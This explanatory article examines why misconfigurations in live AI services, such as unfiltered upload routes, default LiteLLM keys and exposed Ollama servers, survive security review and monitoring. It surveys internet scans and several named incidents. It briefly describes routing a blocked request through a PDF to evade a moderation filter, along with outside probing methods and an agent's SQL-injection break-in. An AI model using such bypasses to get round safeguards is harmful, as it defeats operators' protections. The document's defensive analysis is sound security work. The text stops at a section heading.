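# Why misconfigurations in live AI systems can survive both security review and monitoring

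## Configuration gaps, security review and monitoring explained

A configuration gap is a difference between the protection a system is supposed to have and the protection its running settings give it. For example, a company may decide that only its staff can use an internal chatbot, then put the chatbot on a server that accepts connections from anyone. Strangers can then open it, even though the code and the model work as intended. Organisations mostly rely on security review and runtime monitoring to guard against such mistakes. A security review examines a system before release to decide whether it is safe to launch. Runtime monitoring collects and analyses events from the live system and sends alerts about suspicious ones. Outsiders still keep finding configuration gaps in live AI services, and a gap can survive both controls because of how each one works.

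Configuration here means the settings that determine how a system runs without changing its code or model: access rules, keys, filters, tool permissions, and routes, which are the addresses at which a service accepts requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *configuration settings* slightly more broadly, as any changeable parameters of hardware, software or firmware that affect a system's security or function.

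The usual word for a bad setting is "misconfiguration", which NIST's *misconfiguration* entry defines as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. "Configuration gap" is a narrower term for a setting that fails to provide the protection the owner intended. For example, a demo server with no password has a configuration gap if its design restricts it to staff, but not if the owner wants the public to use it, however unwise that may be. An outsider who finds the server open can't always tell whether the owner intended it to be.

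### Code flaws, configuration gaps and bad model behaviour

Suppose a shop's support assistant tells one customer another customer's home address. The cause may be a code flaw, such as an order-lookup function that doesn't check who is making the request, which a programmer can patch. It may instead be a configuration gap. The function is sound, but the assistant's database account has administrator rights when the design limits it to the current customer's records. An engineer can fix this by changing the account's role, with no new code. The cause may also be the model's behavior. The assistant may have had good reason to read both records, for example because one customer had sent the other a gift, but the model repeated an address that its instructions told it to withhold. The repair is then better training, clearer instructions or limiting the data the model receives. These categories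 overlap somewhat, because instructions to a model are themselves a setting, and an overly broad permission makes any mistake by the model more harmful.

*The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010) makes much the same distinction for ordinary software. It defines a software flaw as an unintended error in design or coding, and a security configuration issue as a use of security settings that weakens the software's security. It adds a third category, feature misuse, in which a useful feature also gives attackers a way to compromise security. For example, an email program that displays formatted links lets a fraudster disguise where a link leads. A chatbot that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's document fits this category fairly well, since following written instructions is what makes it useful, though the paper long predates such systems.

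NIST generally uses "vulnerability" for both software flaws and configuration issues, but its programme for validating automated security-checking tools uses it only for software flaws. A statement that a product has no known vulnerabilities may therefore cover its settings or not, depending on which definition the writer used.

Scarfone and Mell also considered configuration issues unavoidable. Many settings increase security by reducing functionality, so the strictest choice can make software useless. Many others improve security in one way and weaken it in another. If a system locks an account after one wrong password, attackers can't keep guessing, but users who mistype once are locked out, and an attacker can disable every account by entering one wrong password for each. Someone has to choose a value for each setting, and the right value depends on how people use the system, which changes.

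Security misconfiguration ranks second in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a list published by the non-profit group OWASP, up from fifth in 2021 and behind only broken access control. OWASP finds the rise unsurprising, because software engineers keep moving more of an application's behaviour into configuration. The rank is safer to rely on than the percentages behind it, which conflict if taken literally. In its introduction, OWASP gives 3.00% as the share of tested applications with at least one of 16 weakness types in the category. In the longer category text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Security Misconfiguration*, OWASP gives the share with some misconfiguration as 100% and calls 3.00% an average incidence rate. The 3.00% is probably an average across the weakness types. The data, from more than 2.8 million applications, is also weighted towards faults that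 automated tools can find, and it includes no separate rate for AI services.

### Declared state, running state and drift

A system's declared state is the settings given in its design documents and configuration files. Its running state is the settings in force on the live system at a given moment. NIST's closest term for the declared state is *baseline configuration*, which it describes as a documented set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time, and that can change only through change control procedures. "Declared state" is a looser term, because many configuration files go live without any formal agreement on their contents.

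Drift is change in the running state that the declared state does not record. It often starts with legitimate work. Many companies describe their servers and permissions in a template, and a tool sets them up from it. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, which sells such a tool called CloudFormation, notes that customers may change the infrastructure directly while troubleshooting an incident. In an older post, AWS mentions quick fixes to a server's type, a scaling parameter or an access permission. Permission changes are the most worrying of these. If an engineer widens a permission to restore a failing service and doesn't update the template, anyone who later reads the template will get the wrong answer about who has access.

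One remedy is to have software correct the difference. Under OpenGitOps, a set of open standards whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, a system's desired state is written down and versioned, and software agents continuously observe the actual state and try to bring it into line. This corrects much drift but not configuration gaps in general, because the two only partly overlap. An engineer who moves a service to a larger server by hand causes drift without weakening any protection. If the configuration file lacks a rule the design requires, the live system can match the file exactly and still have a gap, which an agent enforcing the file will preserve.

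### The layers of settings in an AI service

An AI service has the same settings as any web service, plus several of its own. A customer's message crosses the network, usually passes through a gateway and a filter, and reaches the model along with standing instructions. The model may call tools or read stored data before it answers, and the service logs some of this activity. A configuration gap can occur at any of these points.

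Network access settings determine who can connect to a system. The typical gap is a model server that its owner meant for the office network but that can be reached at a public address. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, the standard web mechanism for requiring a login. The endpoints without one are not necessarily misconfigured, since some owners may want their endpoint open and others may check identity in another way.

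The gateway sits behind the network and passes requests from a company's applications to one or more model providers, holding the keys to the company's accounts with them. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 providers and ships with a default master key that its operator is supposed to replace. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that the security firm Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and found 294 that accepted the default key, 191 of which required no authentication at all. Replacing the key does not fully protect a gateway, since Wiz also observed attackers querying LiteLLM's running process for its master key. The running state includes things that no file on disk records, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises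 defenders to account for credentials in memory as well as those in files.

Data stores hold uploaded files, customer records and old conversations. Their access settings are separate from the chatbot's login, so a strong password on the chatbot does not protect a store that anyone can read directly. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews found a storage bucket belonging to the AI platform 302.ai open to outsiders. The bucket contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody confirmed malicious access. It also held business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026).

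The system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation to tell the model its role and limits. It counts as configuration because an operator can rewrite it without changing the code or the model. A configuration gap occurs if, for example, a developer swaps in a more permissive prompt to reproduce a customer's complaint and forgets to restore the approved one. Moderation filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that check incoming messages or outgoing replies and block harmful ones. Many can run in a mode that records violations without blocking them, which is useful while staff tune the filter. If staff leave that mode on after launch, the filter is installed and running normally but doesn't block anything.

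Tool permissions govern what the model can do beyond writing text, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The usual gap is that the model has more permissions than it needs. For example, an assistant that only needs to read orders may have a credential that can also issue refunds, and nobody notices because it has never had reason to issue one. These permissions tend to accumulate in the gateway, which may also hold connections to internal systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. So eSecurity Planet recommends that after a gateway break-in, security teams review every credential, connection and downstream service the gateway could reach.

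Logging settings determine which events the service records and how long it keeps them. A service might record every chat message but none of the model's tool calls because someone overlooked a setting. The owner would then have no log evidence of those calls, although the gap itself gives an attacker no access.

NIST is working on guidance for these systems but has not finished it. The project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* describes versions of NIST's general catalogue of security controls adapted to AI, and it lists configuration settings, training data and model weights among the things the guidance should cover. (The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to follow an executive order on terminology.) The most detailed material NIST (2026) has circulated is an annotated outline for predictive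 AI, which leaves chatbots and agents for later.

### What a security review and runtime monitoring consist of

A security review normally begins with the architecture documents. Reviewers ask what an attacker would want and check that it is protected. Automated scanners then search the code and configuration files for known bad patterns, such as a password written into a file. In a penetration test, hired or in-house specialists attack the system, or more often a copy of it, for a fixed period. Finally, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk approves the launch.

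Later changes are meant to go through a smaller version of the same process. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), the NIST manual on the subject, calls for staff to propose each change formally, analyse its effect on security, test it and get it approved before it takes effect. Staff also analyse emergency changes, afterwards if necessary. A configuration control board, which can be quite informal for a small system, approves the changes. Johnson and colleagues wrote that secure settings and control over changes will usually not ensure that a once-secure system stays secure, so somebody also has to monitor it.

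However, they use "monitoring" mainly to mean comparing a system's settings and components with the approved baseline. Most engineers use the word to mean watching events, so a company that says it constantly monitors its AI service could be doing either. Runtime monitoring of events starts with logs of requests, logins, errors and tool calls. Alert rules detect patterns that someone has anticipated, such as fifty failed logins in a minute, and anomaly detection finds departures from the usual traffic. In an AI service, filters on the model's inputs and outputs also produce an event for each message they block. All of this depends on someone being notified, and OWASP considers even good logging of minimal value for identifying incidents if there are no alerts.

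Posture scanning is the automated comparison of a live system's settings with a list of rules. Security teams often run it beside event monitoring and show both on one dashboard, but scanning doesn't need traffic. For example, AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check* rule compares a group of cloud resources with its template and marks the group non-compliant if any resource differs. The check can take several minutes on a large group, so teams run it from time to time rather than on every request. A scan also checks only what its rule specifies, so this one can detect a difference from the template but not a flaw in the template itself.

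Soldjalali (2026), in *How to Secure AI and Find the Gaps in Your Security Operations*, draws on the history of cloud security to argue that teams miss active attacks if they only scan configurations, and ignore root causes if they only watch events. Soldjalali works for Darktrace, which sells monitoring products, and goes on to argue for buying an integrated platform. The lesson holds regardless of this commercial interest, because settings and events are different kinds of data. For example, an overly broad permission produces no event if nobody has used it, and an attacker with a stolen but valid key can get in without changing any settings.

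Testers can also send the live system a request instead of reading its logs and files. In outside probing, people or programs test a live system through the interfaces they can reach, without relying on the owner's description of it. A synthetic check is a more limited test that the owner runs, using a harmless request whose correct response is known in advance.

### The support assistant

The running example is a fictional online retailer that launches an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. Customers type into a chat window, their messages go to a chat route on the company's gateway, and a moderation filter checks each message before the model receives it. The filter blocks abuse and attempts to get the assistant to reveal other people's orders, and it logs each message it blocks. The key claim in the design document is that everything a customer sends passes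 through the filter before it reaches the model. Reviewers read that claim, testers attack the chat route and find the filter working, and the company approves the launch.

Three weeks later the developers add a file-upload route so customers can send a receipt or a photo of a broken kettle. The service extracts any text from the file and passes it to the same model. On this gateway, a filter covers a route only if a line in the configuration file attaches the filter to that route, and nobody writes that line for uploads. A request that the filter would block in the chat window now reaches the model if the customer puts it in a PDF.

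The mismatch is within the declared state, where the design document requires a filter on everything but the configuration file attaches it to only one of the two routes. The upload code and the filter both work as intended, and the model has not yet misbehaved. The running state also matches the configuration file, because the new route was added through that file in an ordinary deployment.

How serious the gap looks depends partly on how one measures coverage, the share of a system's routes, machines or sessions that a control examines. By routes, the filter's coverage has fallen from 100% to 50%. But if uploads make up 3% of requests, the filter still examines 97% of the traffic, and a chart of filtered messages would look much as it did the week before. The retailer could detect the gap with a synthetic check that uploads a harmless file containing a test phrase the filter always blocks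 and records whether the assistant answers, but it has not set one up. Exposure time, the time from when a gap appears until it is repaired, began on the day the upload route went live.

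## What outside probing finds, and how

An outsider could find the gap in the retailer's upload route without reading any of the retailer's documents. They would type a phrase that the filter blocks into the chat window, send the same phrase in a PDF, and see that only the PDF gets an answer. Many outside tests are about this simple. Finding the right machines to test and working out what their responses mean are harder.

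### The steps of a probe

A probe of many systems starts with a list of machines that answer requests from the public internet. Search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys compile these lists by trying internet addresses in bulk and storing the replies. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report that their company's scanners try about 200 ports on every ordinary internet address each day (a port is a numbered channel on which a program listens). The scanners try 300 ports on the large cloud networks at least daily, but a full pass over all 65,000 or so ports takes nine months. A model server on its usual port will therefore probably be listed within a day or two, while one on an unusual port may go unlisted for months.

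Scanning IP addresses alone misses many web services, because they answer only visitors who ask for them by name. Testers get names from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. If a company obtains a certificate for a name beginning with "ai." or "llm.", anyone can read that name in the logs. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr explains how the security firm Intruder exploited companies' habit of naming services after what they are. Intruder collected such names, along with names typical of popular AI tools, and found just over 2 million hosts with about a million exposed services between them.

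Next the tester identifies the software. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, normally uses port 11434 and includes its name in its replies. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) compiled signs like these for 15 AI-related programs, including page titles, reply headers and browser tab icons. They turned the signs into FOFA queries, tested them on known installations, and checked some of the results by hand. A port number alone is weak evidence. According to Durumeric and colleagues, under 3% of web services use port 80, the standard port for unencrypted web traffic.

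To test for missing access control, a tester sends a request that the server should refuse from a stranger. Status code 401 or 403 means that the server refused the request, and 200 generally means that it accepted. The tester tries to choose a request that shows whether access is open without taking any data. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to Ollama servers that listed a model, and a reply from the model showed that the server required no login. This used a little of the owner's computing power but took no stored data, since Ollama doesn't store messages. The replies still revealed more than the testers needed. One offered help with anxiety and sleep problems, and another described an assistant connected to the owner's cloud management systems. Marr writes that the team could not morally explore any further.

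Hou and colleagues also describe their requests as non-destructive and read-only. However, they report that the endpoint (address) that accepts requests to delete a model responded on 28% of the Ollama servers they sampled, and the one for creating a model responded on 9%. It is hard to see how a read-only request could establish either figure. A real deletion request, if it succeeded, would have removed somebody's model.

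The tester then has to find out whose server it is, and this step often fails. More than 210,000 of the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name, only a numerical address. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers made jointly with Censys, could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts even by type of network. The same problem affects systems other than AI. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) explains that roughly 70% of exposed industrial control systems sit on consumer and mobile networks, where registration records often name the telecoms company instead of whoever runs the equipment. If the tester finds the owner, they report the gap and later repeat the same request to check whether the repair worked.

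### Why owners miss what strangers see

An owner checks the systems on its own list, which can differ greatly from the systems that answer an outside prober. In *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026), Zakir Durumeric, who runs Censys, says companies were already struggling to keep track of their software before employees started building their own AI applications. If an employee puts a model server online without telling anyone, the security team has no reason to examine it, but a search engine that scans the internet will still list it.

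Owners also make assumptions about the network. SentinelLABS explains that Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default, and that changing one setting opens it to the public internet. Hou and colleagues contradict this by describing Ollama as public by default, but their account of what causes exposure is compatible with SentinelLABS's description. They argue that developers regard a local service as safe and overlook the ways it can become reachable from elsewhere. For example, many developers run software in containers, which are isolated packages whose own network settings may pass outside traffic to a program the developer considers private.

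Intruder found several servers that their users clearly thought were internal. One ran Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, and exposed the entire logic of a company's chatbot service and a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid their values, but a visitor could perhaps have used the credentials through the chatbot's tools. When staff open a server like this from inside the company, it works as the owner expects. To learn that outsiders can open it too, the owner would have to send a request from outside.

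An outside prober can't always tell a misconfiguration from a deliberate choice. Many of the open chatbots in Intruder's scan were support assistants that companies had evidently put on their websites for the public, with sensible restrictions.

### The LiteLLM scan

Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways is unusually informative because it tested for an open administrator login, which few owners would leave in place on purpose. Of the gateways Wiz found through Shodan in February 2026, 294 (9.6%) accepted the default administrator key, an example printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. Of these, 191 had no key set, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), so they would have accepted any key. The operators of the other 103 had used the guide's key and never replaced it. The example key works on both kinds of gateway, but a tester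 can tell them apart by sending a second request with a made-up key.

Leaving LiteLLM's master key unset was so dangerous because the key was the administrator's credential and setting it also turned authentication on. In versions before 1.82.0-stable, a gateway that started without a master key gave every incoming request full administrator rights. An operator might reasonably have expected that nobody could get in without a key. Anyone who reached such a gateway could read the keys it stored for every model provider, and in Wiz's tests an administrator could also obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on. The Hacker News found no report of an attacker taking cloud credentials this way from a real company.

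The blame for these 191 gateways is open to dispute. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), Wiz's account of the research, lists administrator access by default among its findings and notes that LiteLLM's developers have fixed it. But LiteLLM's security policy treats attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving the key unset, as out of scope. Many of these gaps would not have existed if the default had been safer, or if operators had followed the comment in the setup guide about replacing the key.

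The same research found a code flaw that looks much the same from outside. LiteLLM had a separate login check for tool connections through MCP. The check was meant to let through credentials that another service would verify, but it did not distinguish them from invalid ones and accepted both. Shriki reports that Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of internet-facing gateways. Setting a strong master key did not help because the fault was in the program, so operators had to install an update. A probe can show that a stranger can get in, but finding out why usually requires looking inside the system.

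Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 LiteLLM instances, but it says most appear to be test systems or honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers run to attract and study attackers. The two counts are therefore not comparable, and there is no current figure for how many gateways accept the example key. Decoys may also have inflated the 9.6% found in February, because their operators want attackers to get in, so decoys are probably more likely than real gateways to accept a well-known default key.

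### Scans of Ollama and other tools

Intruder's 2026 scan covered more products. Of the more than 5,200 Ollama servers it queried, 1,652 responded without requiring a login, which Marr reports as 31%. Some forwarded requests to commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a stranger could have used those models at the owner's expense. The rates for other products were far lower (see table). Hou and colleagues had tested some of the same software about a year earlier.

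| Scan | Software | Servers tested | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marr | Ollama | over 5,200 | 1,652 (31%) |
| Marr | Langflow | over 300 | 25 (about 8%) |
| Marr | Flowise | over 2,650 | 92 (about 3%) |
| Marr | Open WebUI | over 12,000 | 24 (0.2%) |
| Hou and colleagues | Ollama | 384 | 309 (80%) |
| Hou and colleagues | Jupyter Notebook | 379 | 53 (14%) |
| Hou and colleagues | Open WebUI | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |

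The differences between products probably come more from their defaults than from how careful their users are. Marr's team read the source code of several tools and found that many have no authentication on a fresh installation and put the first visitor into an account with high privileges. Ollama's interface for other programs has no login unless the operator adds one. Both scans found Ollama far more open than Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often install on top of it.

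The two figures for Ollama, 31% and 80%, are harder to reconcile. Part of the difference comes from how the studies tested servers. Hou and colleagues seem to have counted a server as open if any of its endpoints responded, since no single endpoint responded on more than 289 of the 384 servers, or 75%. The endpoints for generating text, the closest match to Intruder's "Hello", responded on 220, or 57%. The choice of servers may explain much of the rest. Intruder looked for servers with descriptive names and certificates, so their owners had taken at least some trouble over the setup, while most of the services in the 2025 study had no name.

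None of these scans repeated an earlier one closely enough to establish a trend. Marr thinks the problem is getting worse, because the network company Cisco found 18% of exposed servers open in the same way in September 2025. But Cisco and Intruder may well have chosen their servers differently, and a comparison with the 2025 study would suggest a steep improvement.

Hou and colleagues did not test all 320,102 services, partly to avoid burdening other people's machines. They sampled each program separately, aiming for a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Their sample sizes match the standard formula, which starts from

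n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

and reduces this to n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N) when there are only N servers to draw from. This gives 384 of the 155,423 Ollama servers, and 188 of the 365 that ran Ray Serve, a program for hosting models. For Ollama's 80%, the margin works out at about 4 points either way. It accounts only for luck in drawing servers from FOFA's list, and would not reveal that the list itself was out of date or unrepresentative.

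This is a real concern with FOFA. Durumeric and colleagues took 10,000 random addresses, asked several search engines what was running there, and checked which services were still online. They estimate that 20% of FOFA's records were accurate, compared with 68% of Shodan's and 92% of their own. They were evaluating competitors, but the method seems fair and the gap is large. Outdated records could explain a low rate in the 2025 study as easily as well-protected servers could, because a tester would fail to get access in either case. For Open WebUI, protection is the more likely explanation, since Intruder used a different source of hosts and also found almost none open.

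### Why the totals differ

Counts of exposed AI systems vary even more than the rates. Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services in April 2025. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 the previous October. The 2025 study's figure can't be combined with Censys's to show a trend, because the study counted services, and one address can have many. The two counts also cover different products. n8n, a workflow tool now used to connect AI agents to other services, accounts for 113,926 of the hosts in Censys's count but is not among the 15 programs in the 2025 study.

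Counting services can greatly inflate a total. In the 2025 data, 6,206 services under one domain name ran on two addresses. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign of automated hosting from a common template, which is possible. But Durumeric and colleagues warn of machines that give nearly identical replies on many ports without running real services. They remove any host that does this on more than 20 ports, because a few such hosts can add more false services to a full scan than there are real ones. The two addresses, with about 3,000 AI services each, look suspiciously like such hosts.

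Censys has also revised its own numbers. In a preview of its 2026 report, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses running 43 tools, up from about 183,000. Both counts are roughly a tenth higher than those in the final report, but the growth rate is similar, at about 61% in the preview and 63% in the final report. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the counts, at least if Censys applied the same rules to both dates.

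The count also depends on how long the observation lasts. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 distinct Ollama hosts over 293 days, but saw 36% of them only once. Some of these were presumably machines that someone ran only briefly, and others may have been home computers already counted under another address. Hosts that appeared more than 100 times made up only 13% of the total but about three quarters of all sightings. The study's figure of 23,000 persistent hosts is probably a better estimate than 175,108 of how many servers a stranger could use on a given day.

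A system can appear in these counts without being insecure. Sabin points out that Censys's findings don't show whether the deployments are open to attack. Censys did find that 76.1% of the n8n servers that report a version were running one with at least one critical vulnerability, but this reflects missing updates rather than settings. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of Ollama hosts advertised the ability to call tools. An open server is more dangerous if its owner has connected tools, but the advertised ability doesn't show whether they have.

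The speed of change is easier to establish. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on January 5, 2026. Pogorelec writes that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by April 7. A company's New Year inventory would not have listed a product that its employees may have been running by spring.

### What a scan cannot see

Which hosts a tester finds depends on how they search. Intruder's method finds a server called "llm" but misses the same server if it is named after an internal project, and Marr describes the million services as only part of what is out there. Search engines that scan by address also miss services. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys finds 97% of services on the 100 most common ports but 62% across all ports, and it does not comprehensively scan the newer and much larger IPv6 address space.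 Some networks also block scanners or refuse connections from certain countries.

Outside probing can't reach other settings, however good the list is. An internet-wide scan will never find a chatbot that only office staff can open, though it may give every employee access to the payroll. An ordinary test of the retailer's assistant would be unlikely to reveal that its database account can issue refunds, or that the company has stopped logging tool calls. Probes of incoming routes also don't show what a system can reach on the outside. Probing did not uncover the 2026 incidents in which companies left AI security tests connected to the internet.

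The most serious limit of these scans is that testers can't tell from them whether a server went through security review or was monitored. A hobbyist who opens Ollama to the internet to use it from a phone has no security team and no review process. SentinelLABS places about a third of its hosts on telecom and residential networks. Others belong to companies, but a tester who can't identify the owner can't find out whether the owner reviewed the server before launch. The scans are good evidence that configuration gaps are common and that strangers can find them with few resources, but they can't be used to estimate how many gaps got through both review and monitoring.

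### Probes of named systems

When the owner of a misconfigured system is known, we may be able to learn what controls the owner had. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much can be learned about those controls, and the best-known cases are not the most useful.

Of these cases, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows the least sign of any controls. Within days of its launch, Wiz found that outsiders could read and change most of its database. The site's pages contained a database key, which is normal with Supabase, its hosting service, but is safe only if the customer has set row-level rules for which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not set those rules, so the key gave access to about 1.5 million login tokens for agents and about 35,000 email addresses. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.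 Probably nobody reviewed the site's security before launch, so the case clearly illustrates a configuration gap but does not show that a review would have missed it.

In January 2025, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming popular around the world, Wiz listed about 30 of the company's internet-facing subdomains. Most hosted unremarkable material, such as documentation and a status page. Wiz then tried ports other than the usual web ones and found a database that accepted commands from anyone, with no password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz said it ran only queries that showed what the database contained. DeepSeek closed off public access to the database soon after hearing about the problem.

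The exposed data were logs, so DeepSeek was evidently recording events, but recording is only part of monitoring. A log of what users do in a chatbot does not necessarily show connections to the database that stores it. DeepSeek has not said publicly whether anyone watched those connections or reviewed the database before it went live.

Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey, is a more complicated case because it had two faults. In March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli. The agent began with public documentation that described more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. An outsider can't tell whether the missing logins came from the settings, which would make them a misconfiguration, or from the code. The agent found the second fault, a code flaw called SQL injection, in one of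 the 22 endpoints, which saved users' searches to a database. The program inserted part of the incoming request directly into a database command, so an attacker could add their own commands. Requiring a login would not have stopped McKinsey's own employees from exploiting this flaw, and strangers could still have reached the 22 endpoints if McKinsey had corrected only the code.

CodeWall said it could reach 46.5 million chat messages this way, as well as Lilli's system prompts, which it could have rewritten. McKinsey replied that it had fixed the problem within hours of learning of it. It added that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. Both statements can be true, because CodeWall described what an intruder could have reached, while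 McKinsey addressed what anyone did reach.

CodeWall said that Lilli had been running for over two years and that McKinsey's internal scanners had not found the flaw. That would make Lilli a good example of a flaw that survived regular checks, but CodeWall cannot know every check McKinsey ran, and it has a product to sell. McKinsey said in its statement that a security researcher had alerted it to the problem. This suggests that its monitoring had not flagged the problem first, or at least that nobody had acted on an alert.

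OpenAI is the only one of the four whose controls are well documented. It tests its models before release and runs automated monitors on conversations afterwards. In September 2025 it described a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI found flaws in how OpenAI had configured its products, as well as ways to word requests that got around the safeguards. OpenAI fixed a number of them. So capable outsiders can find configuration flaws even at a company with extensive safeguards and a large staff to maintain them.

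OpenAI, however, gave AISI's testers access that a stranger would not have, including early versions of the safeguards and accounts with some protections switched off, so that they could examine one layer at a time. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it leaves open how many a stranger could have found. At least part of the testing also took place before the products launched, when it was a form of security review. Security review may therefore have caught some of the configuration flaws rather than missed them.

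## How security review before release misses a gap

Security reviewers usually have to decide whether to approve a system before it goes live. They infer what its live settings will be from documents, files and often a test copy. Most of these inferences are reasonable, but when one is wrong, even careful reviewers can miss a misconfiguration.

### From submitted design to launch approval

The review of the retailer's support assistant begins with a form on which the developers list the assistant's parts, the data it handles and the addresses at which it accepts requests. The reviewers have to assume that this list is complete, since they can rarely find a server that nobody wrote down. They then read in the design document that everything a customer sends passes through the moderation filter. The document describes what the developers intend, so the reviewers can only infer that the developers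 have built the assistant this way and will keep it this way.

The code and the gateway's configuration file are closer to the live system. A scanner can search them, and a reviewer can read the line that attaches the filter to the chat route. But the reviewer still has to infer that the live gateway will load this version of the file and that no other setting will override it. Scanners come with rules for common mistakes, such as a storage bucket open to the public, but they are unlikely to have a rule that every route on this gateway needs this filter unless someone at the company writes one.

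The review first examines the assistant's behaviour in the penetration test, when testers send abusive messages to the chat route and watch the filter block them. This is the strongest evidence in the review, but it often comes from a copy of the system, which may have different keys, a different network and invented customer records. The testers infer that the live system will respond the same way. A manager then reads a summary of the findings and remaining risks and approves the launch. The manager may not have seen any of the settings, and the approval applies to the assistant as it was that week.

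### Six ways a gap gets through

A reviewer may read a file that no longer matches the running system because of drift. Suppose a few teams at a company have been trying out an internal model server since spring, and its template allows connections only from the office network. In May an engineer opens the server to a contractor's address by hand. In June a reviewer reads the template, which doesn't show the change, and finds nothing wrong.

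Some values aren't in any file, because someone supplies them when the system goes live. Terraform, a popular tool that sets up cloud infrastructure from templates, lets an author declare a variable and leave it blank. This is good practice for passwords and convenient for values that differ between the test and live systems. But a reviewer who sees a blank variable called "allowed_addresses" can't tell whether an engineer will later fill in the office network or the whole internet. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven AI models write Terraform templates. Of the 413 templates that were valid but failed a dry run, 346 failed because a required variable had no value. The study's security scanners only read files, so they could not have judged a value added later.

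If nobody sets a value anywhere, the software's default applies, as with the unset master key that made every visitor to a LiteLLM gateway an administrator. Leon, of the security firm Truffle Security, describes another default in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A new Google Cloud key is "Unrestricted" unless its owner changes it, so it works for every service enabled in the same project. To catch this, a reviewer has to notice that a restriction is missing and know what the product does without one.

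Reviewers also can't examine a component that nobody submits. A sales team might put a demo chatbot online for a trade fair and not think of it as a release. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran on its models. The effort was not a launch review, but like one, it couldn't protect systems outside its scope.

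Two components can each be sound and still be unsafe together. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes an example in the AI agent OpenClaw. One of its handlers for incoming chat messages required a password except for requests from the same machine, a fairly natural shortcut if only the owner's programs run there. But some owners put OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from outside and passes them on. The proxy usually connects from the same machine, so strangers' requests looked local and got in without the password. GitLab lists this as a flaw in OpenClaw, but someone who reviewed the handler and the proxy separately could easily have approved both. Settings can depend on each other in the same way. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024), an analysis of 772 cases, describes errors that arise when someone changes one setting but not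 a related one, sometimes in another component.

Finally, the system can change after approval. For years Google told developers they could safely put keys for services such as Google Maps in a web page's public code. Leon explains that if anyone later enabled Gemini, Google's AI model service, in the same project, an unrestricted Maps key began to work for Gemini too. A stranger could copy the key from the page, read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, and run up the owner's bill. Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of web pages from November 2025, including some of Google's own. Google first said this was intended behaviour, then reclassified it as a bug. A reviewer who approved the web page before Gemini existed would have been right at the time, because the key became unsafe only later, without anyone editing it or the page.

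Reviewing every later change is difficult because there are so many. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reported that large cloud services were deploying hundreds of configuration changes a day. Even reviewing every change may not be enough. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) traced known flaws at Airbnb back to the changes that had introduced them, but some could not be traced to a single change. In their example, one change adds vulnerable code behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code turned off, and a later change turns the flag on, so neither change creates the vulnerability by itself.

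### The support assistant's review

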